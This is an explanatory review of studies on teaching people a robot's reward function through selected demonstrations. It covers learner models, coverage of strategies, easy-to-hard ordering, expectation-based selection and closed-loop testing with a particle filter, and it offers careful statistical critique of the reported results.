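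People scored highest with the threshold model that used physical distance, and significantly higher than those who saw the exact learner's demonstration (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, so assuming that people make some kind of error is not enough. Of the three distance measures, physical distance did best on average and reward distance worst, although the differences fell just short of significance. People may judge a candidate reward function by whether it would produce a path that looks the same, which is easier than working out how much reward a path would lose.

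For a practical teacher, the better comparison is with what people learn from unselected demonstrations. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of eight demonstrations, ranked them by how informative they would be to an exact learner, and used the median set. They showed it to another 33 people and kept 28 in the analysis. The group taught with the best approximate model scored higher than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single demonstration chosen for an exact learner seemed to teach people less than the random set did.

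The number of demonstrations was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = 0.03). The groups that saw more demonstrations also saw different ones, so this doesn't mean that a second demonstration is useless. But it suggests that adding demonstrations without regard to their content is a poor way to teach.

### People who see one strategy expect it every time

The most important feature of the demonstrations was whether they showed both strategies for a situation. Participants usually did well on a test if they had seen the car use the right strategy. If they had seen it use only the other strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had only seen the car merge in front of another car tended to think it always did, even in situations where it would brake and merge behind.

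To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" demonstrations for each strategy. The count is the number of demonstrations of that strategy a participant saw or, if she saw none, minus the number she saw of the opposite strategy. For example, two demonstrations of merging in front and none of merging behind count as +2 for merging in front and −2 for merging behind. The correlation between this count and participants' scores was 0.83.

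That figure overstates how well one can predict an individual's answers. Its p-value is consistent with 42 data points, one for each of six tests in seven groups, so the correlation is between group averages. Huang and colleagues also devised the count after seeing the pattern in the same data. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a 2016 workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, had already reported that coverage was important alongside a model of inexact inference.

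A person who sees the delivery robot take a two-action detour may wrongly conclude that it always goes around mud, whereas a perfect learner would infer only a limit on the mud weight. The run in which the robot goes straight through the mud shows the person that there are exceptions.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a term for coverage to the program's objective:

P(true reward function | demonstrations) + ν × number of strategies shown

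The second term takes effect only when further demonstrations would barely raise the first. The program then adds the most informative demonstration it can find of each missing strategy. Set Cover Optimal Teaching covers constraints on the weights rather than strategies, so it can leave out a strategy that a person needs to see.

In a second study, the researchers recruited 63 people and kept 53. One group saw the best approximate model's demonstrations with the missing strategies added, and scored significantly higher than the group that had seen the random set (p = 0.049). Another group saw one random demonstration of each strategy, including the strategies for situations in which the other car played no part, but did not score significantly higher than the group that had seen the random set (p = 0.159).

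It is less clear why people overgeneralise. They may remember what the car did last time and expect it to do the same again. They may also assume that a helpful teacher would have shown them any exceptions. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) compares demonstrations with language in this respect. If a friend says she ate some of the pizza, you conclude that some is left, because otherwise she would have said she ate it all. Huang and colleagues did not test whether observers make this assumption about demonstrations. If they do, telling them that the demonstrations are incomplete might reduce overgeneralisation.

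### Small groups and several comparisons

The evidence that selected demonstrations beat random ones is weak. With about 27 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a change in teaching materials. The result of p = 0.23 therefore doesn't show whether the best model's demonstrations were better than random ones.

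The significant results, by contrast, could be false positives, because making several comparisons raises the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck. A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models before comparing it with the exact one, which would lower the limit to 0.01, and their p-value was 0.025. They also compared at least three groups with the random group, which would lower the limit to about 0.017, and that p-value was 0.049. They acknowledge that this second result is significant only without such a correction.

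All three comparisons also depend on the same 28 people. If they happened to be unusually poor at the task, every other group would look better than it was. The researchers also recruited these 28 separately, rather than randomly assigning all participants to see either random or selected demonstrations.

It is also uncertain whether the learner model contributes anything once people have seen every strategy. Coverage with the model significantly beat the random set (p = 0.049) and coverage without it did not (p = 0.159), but these results are compatible with the two coverage groups having learned equally well. Huang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between them. Their analysis of all four groups found no sign that coverage helped more with the model than without it. The reported p-value for the overall effect of coverage in that analysis is 0.07, but F(1, 107) = 1.82 corresponds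 to about 0.18. The 1.82 may be a t-value mislabeled as F, since a t of 1.82 would give 0.07.

The tests favoured coverage because they included each strategy equally often. A participant who wrongly believed that the car always merged in front would fail the test on merging behind, but in traffic where this car nearly always merged in front, the same belief would rarely cause a wrong prediction. Every participant also saw the same car with the same weights, so the ranking of the models may not hold for a more cautious car or a different kind of robot.

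Despite these problems, the overgeneralisation is a useful warning, because it appeared across groups that saw quite different demonstrations and takes little effort to address. A teacher who shows a car merging in front of others can also show it merging behind them.

### When the model of the learner is wrong

Huang and colleagues published a longer version of the paper in *Autonomous Robots* in 2019, adding a stronger model of the learner and an analysis of what happens when the teacher's model is wrong. A chapter of Huang's thesis draws on both versions and includes these additions. Its participants and results are the same as in 2017, so the additions aren't a replication.

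The stronger model combines reward inference with memory. To predict what the car will do in a new situation, a person considers how probable each path is under the reward functions she still thinks possible. She also compares the path with what she has seen the car do in situations of the same kind. The path gets a score from each, and the model uses the lower one. For example, merging behind might score 0.6 on reward inference, but if the person has only ever seen the car merge in front, it scores 0 on memory, so she doesn't expect the car to merge behind.

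Huang compared the models' predictions with each group's average confidence in each path. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for reward inference alone, 0.40 for memory alone and 0.40 to 0.61 for the combination, depending on which of the five approximate models it used. The combination fits better, but Huang designed it to explain the pattern in these data and did not test it on new people. When the strategy is the same, the printed formula for memory gives a higher score to a path that is further from the remembered one, presumably by mistake, because the text describes the reverse.

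In the other analysis, Huang first simulated learners that ignored one of the car's five features. Teaching became much less effective when they ignored acceleration or turning. The exact learner was affected most, because the car's path was often not optimal under the four features it considered, so it rejected the weights it was supposed to learn. When the learners ignored acceleration, demonstrations chosen using the threshold model with physical distance taught them best, as they had with real people. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too, because sudden braking is harder to notice in a video than in a car.

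Learners who considered an extra feature did as well as those who considered only the right ones. But Huang counted these learners as correct whatever weight they gave the extra feature, and a wrong belief about it could still lead a person to a wrong prediction. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) proposes a measure of such mismatches, called teaching risk. It indicates how much worse than optimal a policy could be while still looking optimal to a learner with the wrong features.

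Huang also varied how readily the simulated learners rejected candidates. Learners half as ready as the teacher assumed learned almost nothing from any of the sets, while those twice as ready learned well from nearly every set chosen for an approximate learner who compared rewards or positions. A teacher who cannot adjust her model of the learner during the lesson should therefore assume that people will rule out fewer candidates than she expects, and choose demonstrations in which the wrong candidates would produce very different behavior.

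## Ordering demonstrations by difficulty and by what the learner expects

The delivery robot's weights are −3 for mud and −1 for each action. When it takes an eight-action detour around three patches of mud, a perfect learner can set a close limit on the mud weight. To do the same, a person has to count the patches and the extra actions, then divide. Someone who doesn't yet know that mud affects the robot's reward may notice only that the robot took a long route. The demonstrations that would teach a perfect learner fastest may therefore be the hardest for a beginner to use.

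Lee therefore distinguishes a demonstration's information gain, which is how much it should reduce uncertainty about the reward function, from its informativeness, which is how much it actually reduces a person's uncertainty. He turned to education research to bring the two closer.

### Teaching slightly beyond what the learner can do alone

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for tasks that a student can't yet do alone but can do with the right help. He theorized that students learn best in this zone. Lee reports that the language app Duolingo uses a working definition in which a question is in the zone if the user has an 81% chance of answering it correctly.

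The zone depends on the learner. An automated car could start by showing a novice an ordinary drive on an open road, then move to a quick lane change before an exit, where it has to trade efficiency against caution. The open-road drive would bore someone who already knows how the car drives.

Scaffolding is the help a teacher gives a learner with a task she can't yet do alone. In a 1976 paper on tutoring, Wood, Bruner and Ross described ways to provide it, such as giving the learner less to handle at once or demonstrating part of the solution. Brian Reiser later argued that scaffolding should also sometimes make a task harder, by presenting the learner with something that conflicts with her beliefs. Lee and his co-authors tried simplification in a 2021 paper and added conflict in 2022.

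### Sorting demonstrations from easy to hard

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the more a demonstration narrows down the possible reward weights, the more effort a person needs to learn from it. They measured this by the size of the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class, the set of weights that would have produced the same behaviour. A large class means an easy demonstration. Their program builds a lesson backwards, from the hardest demonstration to the easiest:

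1. It runs Set Cover Optimal Teaching, Brown and Niekum's method, to find the few demonstrations that together limit the weights as tightly as possible. These will end the lesson.
2. It sorts all possible demonstrations by the size of their class. The delivery game in the study had 25,600 of them.
3. It divides them into six clusters of similar size and draws candidates from every other cluster, so that successive demonstrations differ clearly in difficulty.
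4. From each pool of candidates, it keeps those that look most like the demonstration chosen just before, and picks the one with the least visual clutter.
5. It reverses the list, so that the learner sees the easiest demonstration first.

The fourth step is meant to help the learner find the cause of a change in behaviour. If two scenes differ only in one patch of mud, and the robot goes straight in one and detours in the other, that patch must be the reason. Irrelevant patches elsewhere on the grid could suggest a false pattern. Lee and his co-authors cite research showing that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, and that explaining can impair learning when it leads people to a misleading pattern.

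The researchers tested the program with three grid games. In one, an agent delivered a package and lost points for entering mud. In another, it chose between two goals with different rewards. In the third, it could fetch a skateboard and then lose fewer points for each later action. Coloured shapes replaced the mud, packages and skateboards so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. After watching the demonstrations for a game, each participant traced the agent's best route in six new layouts: two easy, two medium and two hard. An answer counted as correct only if the route earned the highest possible reward.

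### What people learned from the sorted lessons

The first experiment compared demonstrations that revealed a low, medium or maximum amount of information. Each of the 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations per game, all from the same level. Those who saw the most informative demonstrations answered 61% of the tests correctly, compared with 65% for medium and 67% for low. Lee's thesis later describes this as confirmation that the most informative demonstrations led to the poorest learning, but with 18 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The result counts against the prediction that people would learn most from the most informative demonstrations.

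Participants also tended to rate the demonstrations as less informative when the calculated information was higher (rank correlation −0.28, p = 0.04). Ratings of mental effort and puzzlement didn't differ significantly. Lee and his co-authors suspect that people couldn't take in so much information at once, and that two or three demonstrations were too few for learners who benefit from repetition.

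The second experiment tested the order and visual design of the demonstrations. Each of 108 participants saw five demonstrations per game. One group saw them from easy to hard, another saw the same demonstrations in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative ones. Half of each group saw simple scenes that were similar to one another, and the other half saw cluttered scenes that varied more.

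Easy-to-hard lessons gave no overall advantage. People who had seen them scored 89% on easy tests and 69% on medium tests, the same as people who had seen the reverse order. People who had seen only informative demonstrations scored 85% and 62%, but the differences were not significant. On hard tests, the informative-only group scored 46% and the easy-to-hard group scored 34%, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05). Starting with easy cases therefore seems to have left people with less practice on difficult ones.

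The reversed lesson is the cleanest test of sequence in either paper, because it changed only the order of the demonstrations. It doesn't support the idea that people learn a reward function better when the easy examples come first. One reason may be that the order didn't really run from easy to hard. The size of the class doesn't depend on what the learner already knows, so if a demonstration were shown twice in a row, the program would treat it as equally informative both times.

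The visual changes had clearer benefits. People who saw simple, similar scenes answered 45% of the hard tests correctly, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered, varied ones (p < 0.001). There was no such difference on the easy and medium tests, presumably because people could already follow the demonstrations they needed. But people who saw the simple, similar scenes reported more mental effort and more puzzlement. Some had mistaken two nearly identical scenes for the same one and couldn't understand why the agent behaved differently. They couldn't replay earlier demonstrations to check. Lee and his co-authors suggest putting such scenes side by side and outlining the patch of mud that distinguishes them.

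### Starting from what the learner expects

In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues made the value of a demonstration depend on the learner's present beliefs. A demonstration teaches her something if the robot does what she didn't expect. The program therefore works out what she probably expects in each environment and looks for a useful surprise:

1. It starts with the set of reward weights that the learner might believe. In the study, this was every combination in which actions cost something.
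2. It takes a random sample of weights from this set.
3. For each possible demonstration, it calculates the best route under each sampled set of weights. This is the route that a learner with that belief would expect.
4. It compares the robot's real route with each expected one. Wherever they have different feature counts, the comparison gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy.
5. It applies all these inequalities to the learner's set of beliefs and measures how much smaller the set becomes.
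6. It shows the demonstration that shrinks the set most, updates the beliefs and repeats from step 2 until nothing would shrink the set further.

The program measures the shrinkage by dividing the old area by the new one, because subtraction would undervalue some useful demonstrations. If the learner knows the mud weight well but nothing about recharging, her beliefs form a long, narrow strip with little area, so even a demonstration that teaches her a lot about recharging removes only a small area.

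Suppose an observer has seen the robot take two extra actions to avoid one patch of mud. She knows that each action has a weight of −1, so she has learned from the detour that the mud weight is −2 or lower. The program samples four mud weights that she might believe, −2.5, −5, −7 and −10, and evaluates three streets. On each street, the straight route takes six actions and crosses one patch of mud.

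| Length of the detour | What the robot does | Sampled beliefs that predict this | What the observer can conclude | Share of the sphere of weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 extra actions | Takes the detour | 4 of 4 | Nothing new | 7.4% |
| 4 extra actions | Goes through the mud | 1 of 4 | Mud weight is −4 or higher | 3.5% |
| 8 extra actions | Goes through the mud | 3 of 4 | Mud weight is −8 or higher | 5.4% |

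The program chooses the street with the four-action detour, which divides the remaining area by 2.1. The street with the eight-action detour would divide it by only 1.4, because most of the sampled beliefs already predict that the robot won't go that far to avoid one patch.

### Why one-action deviations can miss the point

Standard IRL, as the 2021 program used it, doesn't account for what the learner expects. It changes one action on the robot's route and assumes that the robot continues as well as it can from there. On the eight-action street, a robot that stepped aside before the mud would do best to return and go through it. That route crosses the same amount of mud with two more actions, so comparing it with the straight route shows only that actions don't earn reward and sets no limit on the mud weight. An observer who expected the robot to go all the way round the mud would learn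 that the weight is −8 or higher.

One-action deviations sometimes include the detour. On the four-action street, a robot that had already taken one step towards the detour would lose 9 points by finishing it and 10 by turning back, so it would finish the detour. Standard IRL would then find the same limit as the observer.

In one deviation that Lee and colleagues illustrate, the robot first avoids mud and later goes through it. They point out that no reward function in that game would produce such a route. A person may be wrong about the robot's reward function, but she probably bases her expectation on some consistent idea of it. Standard IRL can therefore undervalue a demonstration by leaving out the comparison she would make. It can also overvalue one by counting comparisons that would never occur to her, since people who seek an explanation usually consider only a few alternatives.

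The new method may also overvalue demonstrations. It adds up the inequalities from all the sampled beliefs, although one person probably expects only one or two routes. An observer who guessed a mud weight of −2.5 would correctly predict that the robot goes straight through on the four-action street. Seeing her guess confirmed, and with no contrasting route in mind, she might not notice that the demonstration also rules out −5.

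The 2022 paper also includes a method meant to simplify lessons by adding features gradually. The delivery robot would first show only trade-offs between mud and actions, then trade-offs between recharging and actions, and finally cases that involved all three. The method starts with the features that appear in the most inequalities, because these are useful for comparison. It must check every combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so it wouldn't suit an agent with dozens of them.

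### How hard a test is for a particular learner

An observer who can predict most of the robot's behaviour may still fail a test that depends on an exact reward weight. The 2021 paper measured a test's difficulty by the size of the correct answer's behaviour equivalence class, which is the set of reward weights that lead to the right route. When this set is large, a rough idea of the robot's priorities is enough to find the route. Across the two 2021 experiments, people answered 89% of easy tests correctly, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests.

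This measure failed when the agent left immediately, which it could do in the 2021 games if the penalties for finishing the task outweighed the reward. Leaving fits about half of all possible weights, so the measure classed it as easy, but people in trial runs found it hard to predict. Lee suggests that they looked for the best way to do the task and didn't consider whether the agent would do it at all. He and his co-authors filtered such misleading examples out of the demonstrations and tests, and removed the option to leave from the 2022 games.

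The 2022 measure bases a test's difficulty on the share of the learner's beliefs that would lead her to the right answer, shown in the third column of the table above. For a learner with those four beliefs, the two-action street is a very easy test, because every belief predicts the detour. The four-action street is a hard one, because only one belief in four predicts that the robot will go through the mud. A learner who already knew that the mud weight was between −4 and −2 would find both tests easy. The 2021 measure gives each street the same difficulty for both learners.

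The table also shows how far the program's choice is from Duolingo's rule of thumb. An observer picking one of the four beliefs at random would have a 25% chance of predicting the demonstration that the program selects. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Duolingo's, because watching a demonstration is easier than answering a question, but the program clearly favors demonstrations that would greatly surprise the observer.

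### The 2022 study

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online, divided them equally among four groups and excluded four participants with very poor scores. Two groups saw demonstrations chosen according to their expectations, and two saw lessons built with the 2021 method. In each pair, one group was introduced to the features gradually. The games were delivery, a game with two kinds of penalized tile, and a new version of the skateboard game in which a marked path also reduced the penalty for moving. Participants knew which features counted but had to infer the weights. They saw five demonstrations in each of the first two games and seven in the skateboard game, and this time they could replay them. All four lessons would have narrowed the possible weights equally by the end for a perfect learner.

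Participants answered 86% of easy tests correctly, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, so the new measure predicted difficulty. But the researchers gave everyone the same tests, ranked for an imaginary learner who knew only whether each weight was positive or negative. The study therefore shows that the measure works for an average learner, as the 2021 measure did, but not that tailoring the new measure to one person's beliefs makes it more accurate.

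Choosing demonstrations based on what people expected raised scores on hard tests from 37% with the 2021 method to 44% (p = 0.048), but lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). People taught this way reported more mental effort, replayed demonstrations slightly more often and took longer over each test.

Adding features gradually had no significant effect on scores, mental effort or perceived informativeness. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features were too few for it to help. The results for the separate groups are less simple:

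| Demonstrations chosen by | Features added gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests | Median effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |
| The 2021 method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| The learner's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| The learner's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |

The poor result on easy tests came entirely from the group that had expectation-based demonstrations without the gradual introduction of features. The group that had both did as well on easy tests as any other group and scored highest on hard ones, but it was also the group that reported more effort. The average loss on easy tests and the average increase in effort therefore came from different groups. The gradual introduction may have prevented the loss, although the four groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.12).

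The loss may also come from how the researchers equalized the number of demonstrations. Without gradual features, expectation-based selection would have finished the lesson in fewer demonstrations than the other methods, so in two of the three games the researchers chose demonstrations with 70% of the greatest possible information gain. That group therefore didn't see the lesson the method would normally produce.

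### Why the gains appeared only on hard tests

When Lee re-examined both papers' data for his thesis, he found that the main differences in test scores were significant only in the skateboard game. In the 2022 study, people who had seen expectation-based demonstrations answered 49% of the hard skateboard tests correctly, compared with 27% for the 2021 method. On the easy tests, they answered 59% correctly, compared with 77% for the 2021 method. These gaps could account for nearly all of the average differences across the three games. The 2021 advantages of unsorted lessons and of cleaner visuals on hard tests were also significant only in the skateboard game. But the extra mental effort in the 2022 study was significant only in the tiles game, so the better scores don't seem to have required it.

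Lee attributes the results in the skateboard game to the extra planning it requires. In the delivery game, a person can consider each patch of mud separately. To predict whether the agent will fetch the skateboard, she has to add the distance to the skateboard to the distance from there to the goal, then compare the total penalty with the penalty for walking. Surprising demonstrations may help most where a learner can't guess the trade-off. Lee proposed this explanation after the results, and two or three games are too few to test it.

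People may also have copied behaviour instead of inferring rewards. Someone who memorises routes will do best on tests that resemble the demonstrations, which would explain why the 2021 group that saw only highly informative demonstrations did best on hard tests. It would also explain why the 2022 learners improved on hard tests but got worse on easy ones. Someone who had worked out the reward weights more precisely should have done at least as well on both.

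Participants' comments suggest a mixture of reward inference and copying. Two people independently classified 47 comments from the 2021 experiments, judging that 25 and 27 described weighing up rewards, 7 and 9 described copying, and the rest were unclear. One participant wrote that yellow tiles "should be avoided, but not always", which the researchers gave as an example of copying. Reward inference was more common in the experiment with five demonstrations per game than in the one with two or three, so people may fall back on copying when they have seen too few demonstrations to work out the agent's reasons. But the comments were optional, and the tutorial had told everyone that the agent's score depended on weighted features, which may have encouraged them to think in those terms.

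Lee considers whether people better remembered the later demonstrations, which conveyed the information needed for hard tests. That can't fully explain the 2022 result, because the lessons built with the 2021 method also ended with their most informative demonstrations. Memory could explain the difference only if the expectation-based lessons contained more demonstrations that resembled the hard tests.

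Another possibility is that the expectation-based lessons moved too fast. The program was meant to ease people in, but it looked for the largest available reduction in uncertainty at every step, so the first demonstrations may have been too surprising. The group that was introduced to the features gradually scored high on the easy tests, which fits this explanation. The 70% rule fits it less well, because the group that scored worst on the easy tests had already received smaller steps in two of the games.

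Researchers can use the zone of proximal development to explain any result after the fact, by saying that a demonstration was within people's zone if they learned from it and too easy or too hard if they didn't. To test the idea, they would have to predict beforehand how large a surprise each person could learn from, then show people smaller and larger surprises. The 2022 program couldn't do this because it had no information about each learner's actual progress. After each demonstration, it updated its estimate of the learner's beliefs as if she had drawn every inference correctly, then used that estimate to choose the next demonstration.

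## Testing the learner and adapting the lesson

A fixed sequence of demonstrations can go wrong when a learner misreads an early one. Suppose the delivery robot takes a two-action detour around mud, but an observer overlooks the mud and concludes that the robot prefers that side of the street. In the next demonstration, the robot goes straight through mud instead of taking a four-action detour. This should show her that the penalty for mud is not very large, but she doesn't know there is a penalty, so she may decide that mud makes no difference to the robot. The program then moves on to recharging stations, and she keeps making wrong predictions about mud.

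In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suspect that their 2022 lessons moved on too quickly, which could explain the lower scores on easy tests. Their new program tests the learner during the lesson and uses her answers to decide what to show next.

Testing can also help the observer learn. People learn more when they spend some of their study time answering questions than when they spend all of it on the material, a finding psychologists call the "testing effect." An observer who has to trace the robot's route herself may therefore learn more than one who watches another demonstration.

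### From demonstration to retest

The program divides the reward function into limits on the weights, such as "mud costs at least two actions". A lesson covers a few related limits. The lessons introduce the features gradually, as in the 2022 study, and each follows the same steps:

1. The program shows demonstrations that each add one new limit, for example a lower limit on the cost of mud and then an upper one.
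2. It gives the learner a diagnostic test for each limit, asking her to trace the robot's route in a new layout.
3. If she is wrong, it immediately shows her the correct route beside her own.
4. It shows a remedial demonstration that addresses her mistake.
5. It gives her another test on the same point.
6. If she is wrong again, it continues with tests and corrections, but no further demonstrations, until she gets one right.

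A learner who passes all the diagnostic tests goes straight to the next lesson. The program identifies a mistake by comparing the learner's route with the correct one, so the remedial demonstration may cover a limit that the lesson did not. Remedial demonstrations use simple scenes that draw attention to the relevant trade-off. The tests use cluttered scenes that look different from the demonstrations, which makes it harder to pass by copying.

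### A set of weighted guesses

The program must estimate what the learner believes before it can choose a useful remedial demonstration. The 2022 program kept every set of weights that satisfied all the inequalities so far, which doesn't work when a learner's answer contradicts something she has supposedly learned. Suppose she has seen a demonstration showing that crossing mud is at most as bad as taking four actions, and then predicts that the robot will take a four-action detour around one patch. Her prediction implies that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking four actions, so the program would keep only the weights that make the two equally bad.

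The 2024 program uses a particle filter, a method that engineers also use to estimate a robot's position from unreliable sensors. Each particle is a guess about the reward weights that the learner has in mind, and its own weight shows how probable the guess is. After each demonstration or test answer, the program updates every guess:

new probability ∝ old probability × factor

The factor depends on which side of the new limit the guess is on:

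- factor = 1 if the guess fits the demonstration or answer;
- factor = exp(κ μ · x) if it does not.

Here x is the guessed list of reward weights, scaled to length 1, and μ is the direction at right angles to the limit, pointing towards the side that fits. On the other side, μ · x is negative, and it falls towards −1 as the guess gets further from the limit. The number κ sets how quickly the factor falls. Lee and his co-authors set κ to 2, so a single limit never reduces a guess's value to less than about 14% of what it was, relative to the guesses that fit.

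In a simplified example, the program considers three guesses about the learner's belief: that the penalty for mud equals 1, 3 or 5 actions. If a guess doesn't fit, the program multiplies that guess's probability by 0.2. It then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

| What happens | Mud costs 1 action | Mud costs 3 actions | Mud costs 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
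| The robot takes a two-action detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| The learner wrongly predicts a four-action detour | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| The robot goes through mud instead of taking a four-action detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| The learner gets a similar test right | 14% | 71% | 14% |

After her wrong prediction, the program estimates that she probably thinks crossing mud is as bad as taking five actions. Showing her another two-action detour would not help, because she would already expect the robot to take it. She would also expect the robot to take a four-action detour, so seeing it go straight through the mud instead should correct her. The program can't tell from the demonstration alone whether she has understood it. The correct guess becomes much more probable than the other two only after the retest, which gives the program better evidence.

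The actual rule changes the probabilities more slowly. If we ignore recharging, the detour multiplies the probability of the one-action guess by 0.53, and the learner's wrong prediction multiplies the probability of the three-action guess by 0.86. The second factor is close to 1 because a cost of three actions is only just on the wrong side of the four-action limit. The constants printed in the paper would also halve the factor as soon as a guess crossed the limit. These figures instead follow the paper's text, which describes no such jump.

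### Resampling and resetting

A real particle filter uses many more guesses, and after a few updates most of them have almost no weight. The program checks for this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared probabilities)

For three equally probable guesses, this number is 3. After the learner's wrong prediction in the table, it is about 1.5. When the number falls below a set threshold, the program resamples. It draws a new set of guesses, picking the probable ones more often, and shifts each slightly at random to avoid exact copies. Resampling too often would make the guesses so similar that the program could not follow a change in the learner's beliefs.

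Sometimes an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses. A learner who has answered several questions about mud correctly may then predict a route that makes sense only if the robot likes mud. If the total weight of the guesses falls below another threshold after an update, the program resets the filter by adding new guesses that are mostly consistent with her latest answer. Engineers use a similar reset when someone has picked up a robot and put it down elsewhere.

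To choose the next demonstration, the program applies the 2022 method to 25 guesses that are well spread out. This has to be quick because the learner is waiting, so Lee and his co-authors calculated the best behaviour for 2,500 sets of weights beforehand, and the program uses the set closest to each guess. The program chooses from a list of all the possible grids. Lee, Simmons and Admoni note in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)* that producing such a list can take a lot of computing, and that the method would need to divide a continuous environment into separate states and actions.

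### What the 2024 study found

The researchers recruited 206 people online and taught them the delivery game and a skateboard game. They told participants which features counted but not the weights. There were three groups:

- The demonstrations-only group saw a fixed sequence, chosen with the 2022 method.
- The feedback group also took a diagnostic test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they were wrong.
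- The full group also received remedial demonstrations and retests.

All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard game, so the feedback group took tests in place of some demonstrations. The researchers excluded two people from the full group, one who passed every diagnostic test and one who needed an unusually large number of retests, leaving 68 people in each group. After each game's lessons, participants took six tests of the same kind as in the earlier studies.

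The main measure was regret, the reward that a participant's route lost compared with the best one. Lee gives the averages for each game in his thesis:

| Group | Delivery | Skateboard | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.210 | 0.624 | 0.42 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.162 | 0.412 | 0.29 |
| Full | 0.160 | 0.328 | 0.24 |

The full group's regret was 43% lower than the demonstrations-only group's (p = 0.027), or about 41% lower when calculated from the figures for the separate games. The feedback group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The full method's advantage came mainly from the skateboard game, where it was significant (p = 0.014).

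These units are easier to interpret as unnecessary actions. The researchers scaled the reward weights so that each unnecessary action reduced the reward by about 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.72 in the skateboard game. People who saw only demonstrations therefore lost about one action's worth of reward per test in either game. The full group lost about three-quarters of an action's worth in the delivery game and just under half in the skateboard game. A 43% reduction is proportionally large, but these participants were already making fairly small errors on average.

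The result also depends on the choice of measure. Lee and his co-authors considered counting the exactly optimal routes, as in their earlier studies, but that count showed no significant difference between the groups. They chose regret because it also distinguishes small mistakes from large ones. That is a good reason, but correcting for two measures would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the reported p-value is just above 0.025.

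The groups' ratings did not differ significantly overall for attention (p = 0.21), ease of learning (p = 0.13), how much each demonstration or test helped (p = 0.22) or how well people felt they understood the agent (p = 0.41). In the skateboard game, the feedback group rated ease of learning lower than the demonstrations-only group did (2.64 out of 5 versus 3.21, p = 0.006). Several people in the feedback group asked for more demonstrations. Lee suggests that people find it frustrating to learn they are wrong without getting further help. He also writes in his thesis that people found the full method easier to use in one of the games, but the results he reports don't show a significant difference between the full and demonstrations-only groups.

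Participants also guessed the reward weights after each game, and Lee checked whether they had the signs right, meaning whether they knew what raised the agent's reward and what lowered it. In the delivery game, 40 of the 68 people in the full group did, compared with 34 of the 66 people in the demonstrations-only group whose guesses the researchers recorded. In the skateboard game, 37 of 68 and 36 of 66 did. Many people got signs wrong even after the full lesson, which Lee takes as further evidence that people don't infer rewards the way an IRL algorithm does.

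### Feedback or adaptation

Tests and feedback seem to have produced most of the improvement, accounting for about three-quarters of the difference in average regret between the demonstrations-only group and the full group. In the delivery game, the feedback group did almost exactly as well as the full group. Remedial demonstrations and retests seem to have helped only in the skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.412 to 0.328.

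This division is uncertain because neither step was statistically significant alone. With 68 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. Feedback could therefore have produced nearly all of the improvement or very little of it.

The study also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of testing, because the feedback group received both. That group had practised tracing routes before the final tests, while the demonstrations-only group had only watched. Feedback is also partly a demonstration, since it shows the correct route in a new layout. It may be more effective than an ordinary demonstration because the learner has just made a prediction and can see where it was wrong.

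Unlike feedback alone, the full method gave people a demonstration related to their mistake and required them to pass a retest before moving on. Struggling learners could also receive more teaching than anyone in the other groups, because the researchers had equalised only the median number of demonstrations and tests. They ran the full method first to find that median, so they could not randomly assign people to all three groups at the same time.

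None of these comparisons shows whether the particle filter improved the lessons. To find out, researchers could give some learners remedial demonstrations chosen for someone else. If those learners did as well as people who received demonstrations chosen for them, the benefit would come from extra practice rather than from matching the demonstration to the mistake.

### Correcting the robot's mistakes

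A wrong prediction can be useful teaching material. Maths teachers sometimes show pupils an incorrect solution and ask them to explain and correct the error. For example, a pupil might explain why 0.9 is larger than 0.34, even though 9 is smaller than 34. Research on such "erroneous examples" has found benefits mainly in tests taken some time after the lesson.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, compared three forms of test using the delivery and skateboard games. All 39 participants received the same fixed lesson with tests and feedback. The 14 people in the control group traced the robot's route. Another 13 traced it and explained their reasoning in a text box. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, and then traced and explained the correct one. Narayan based the incorrect routes on common mistakes in the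 2024 study, such as cutting through mud after underestimating the penalty.

Everyone took a test right after the lessons, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test. The form of the lesson tests had no significant effect on the number of optimal routes or on regret in either test. It also had no significant effect on how much people felt they had learned or how taxing they found the lesson.

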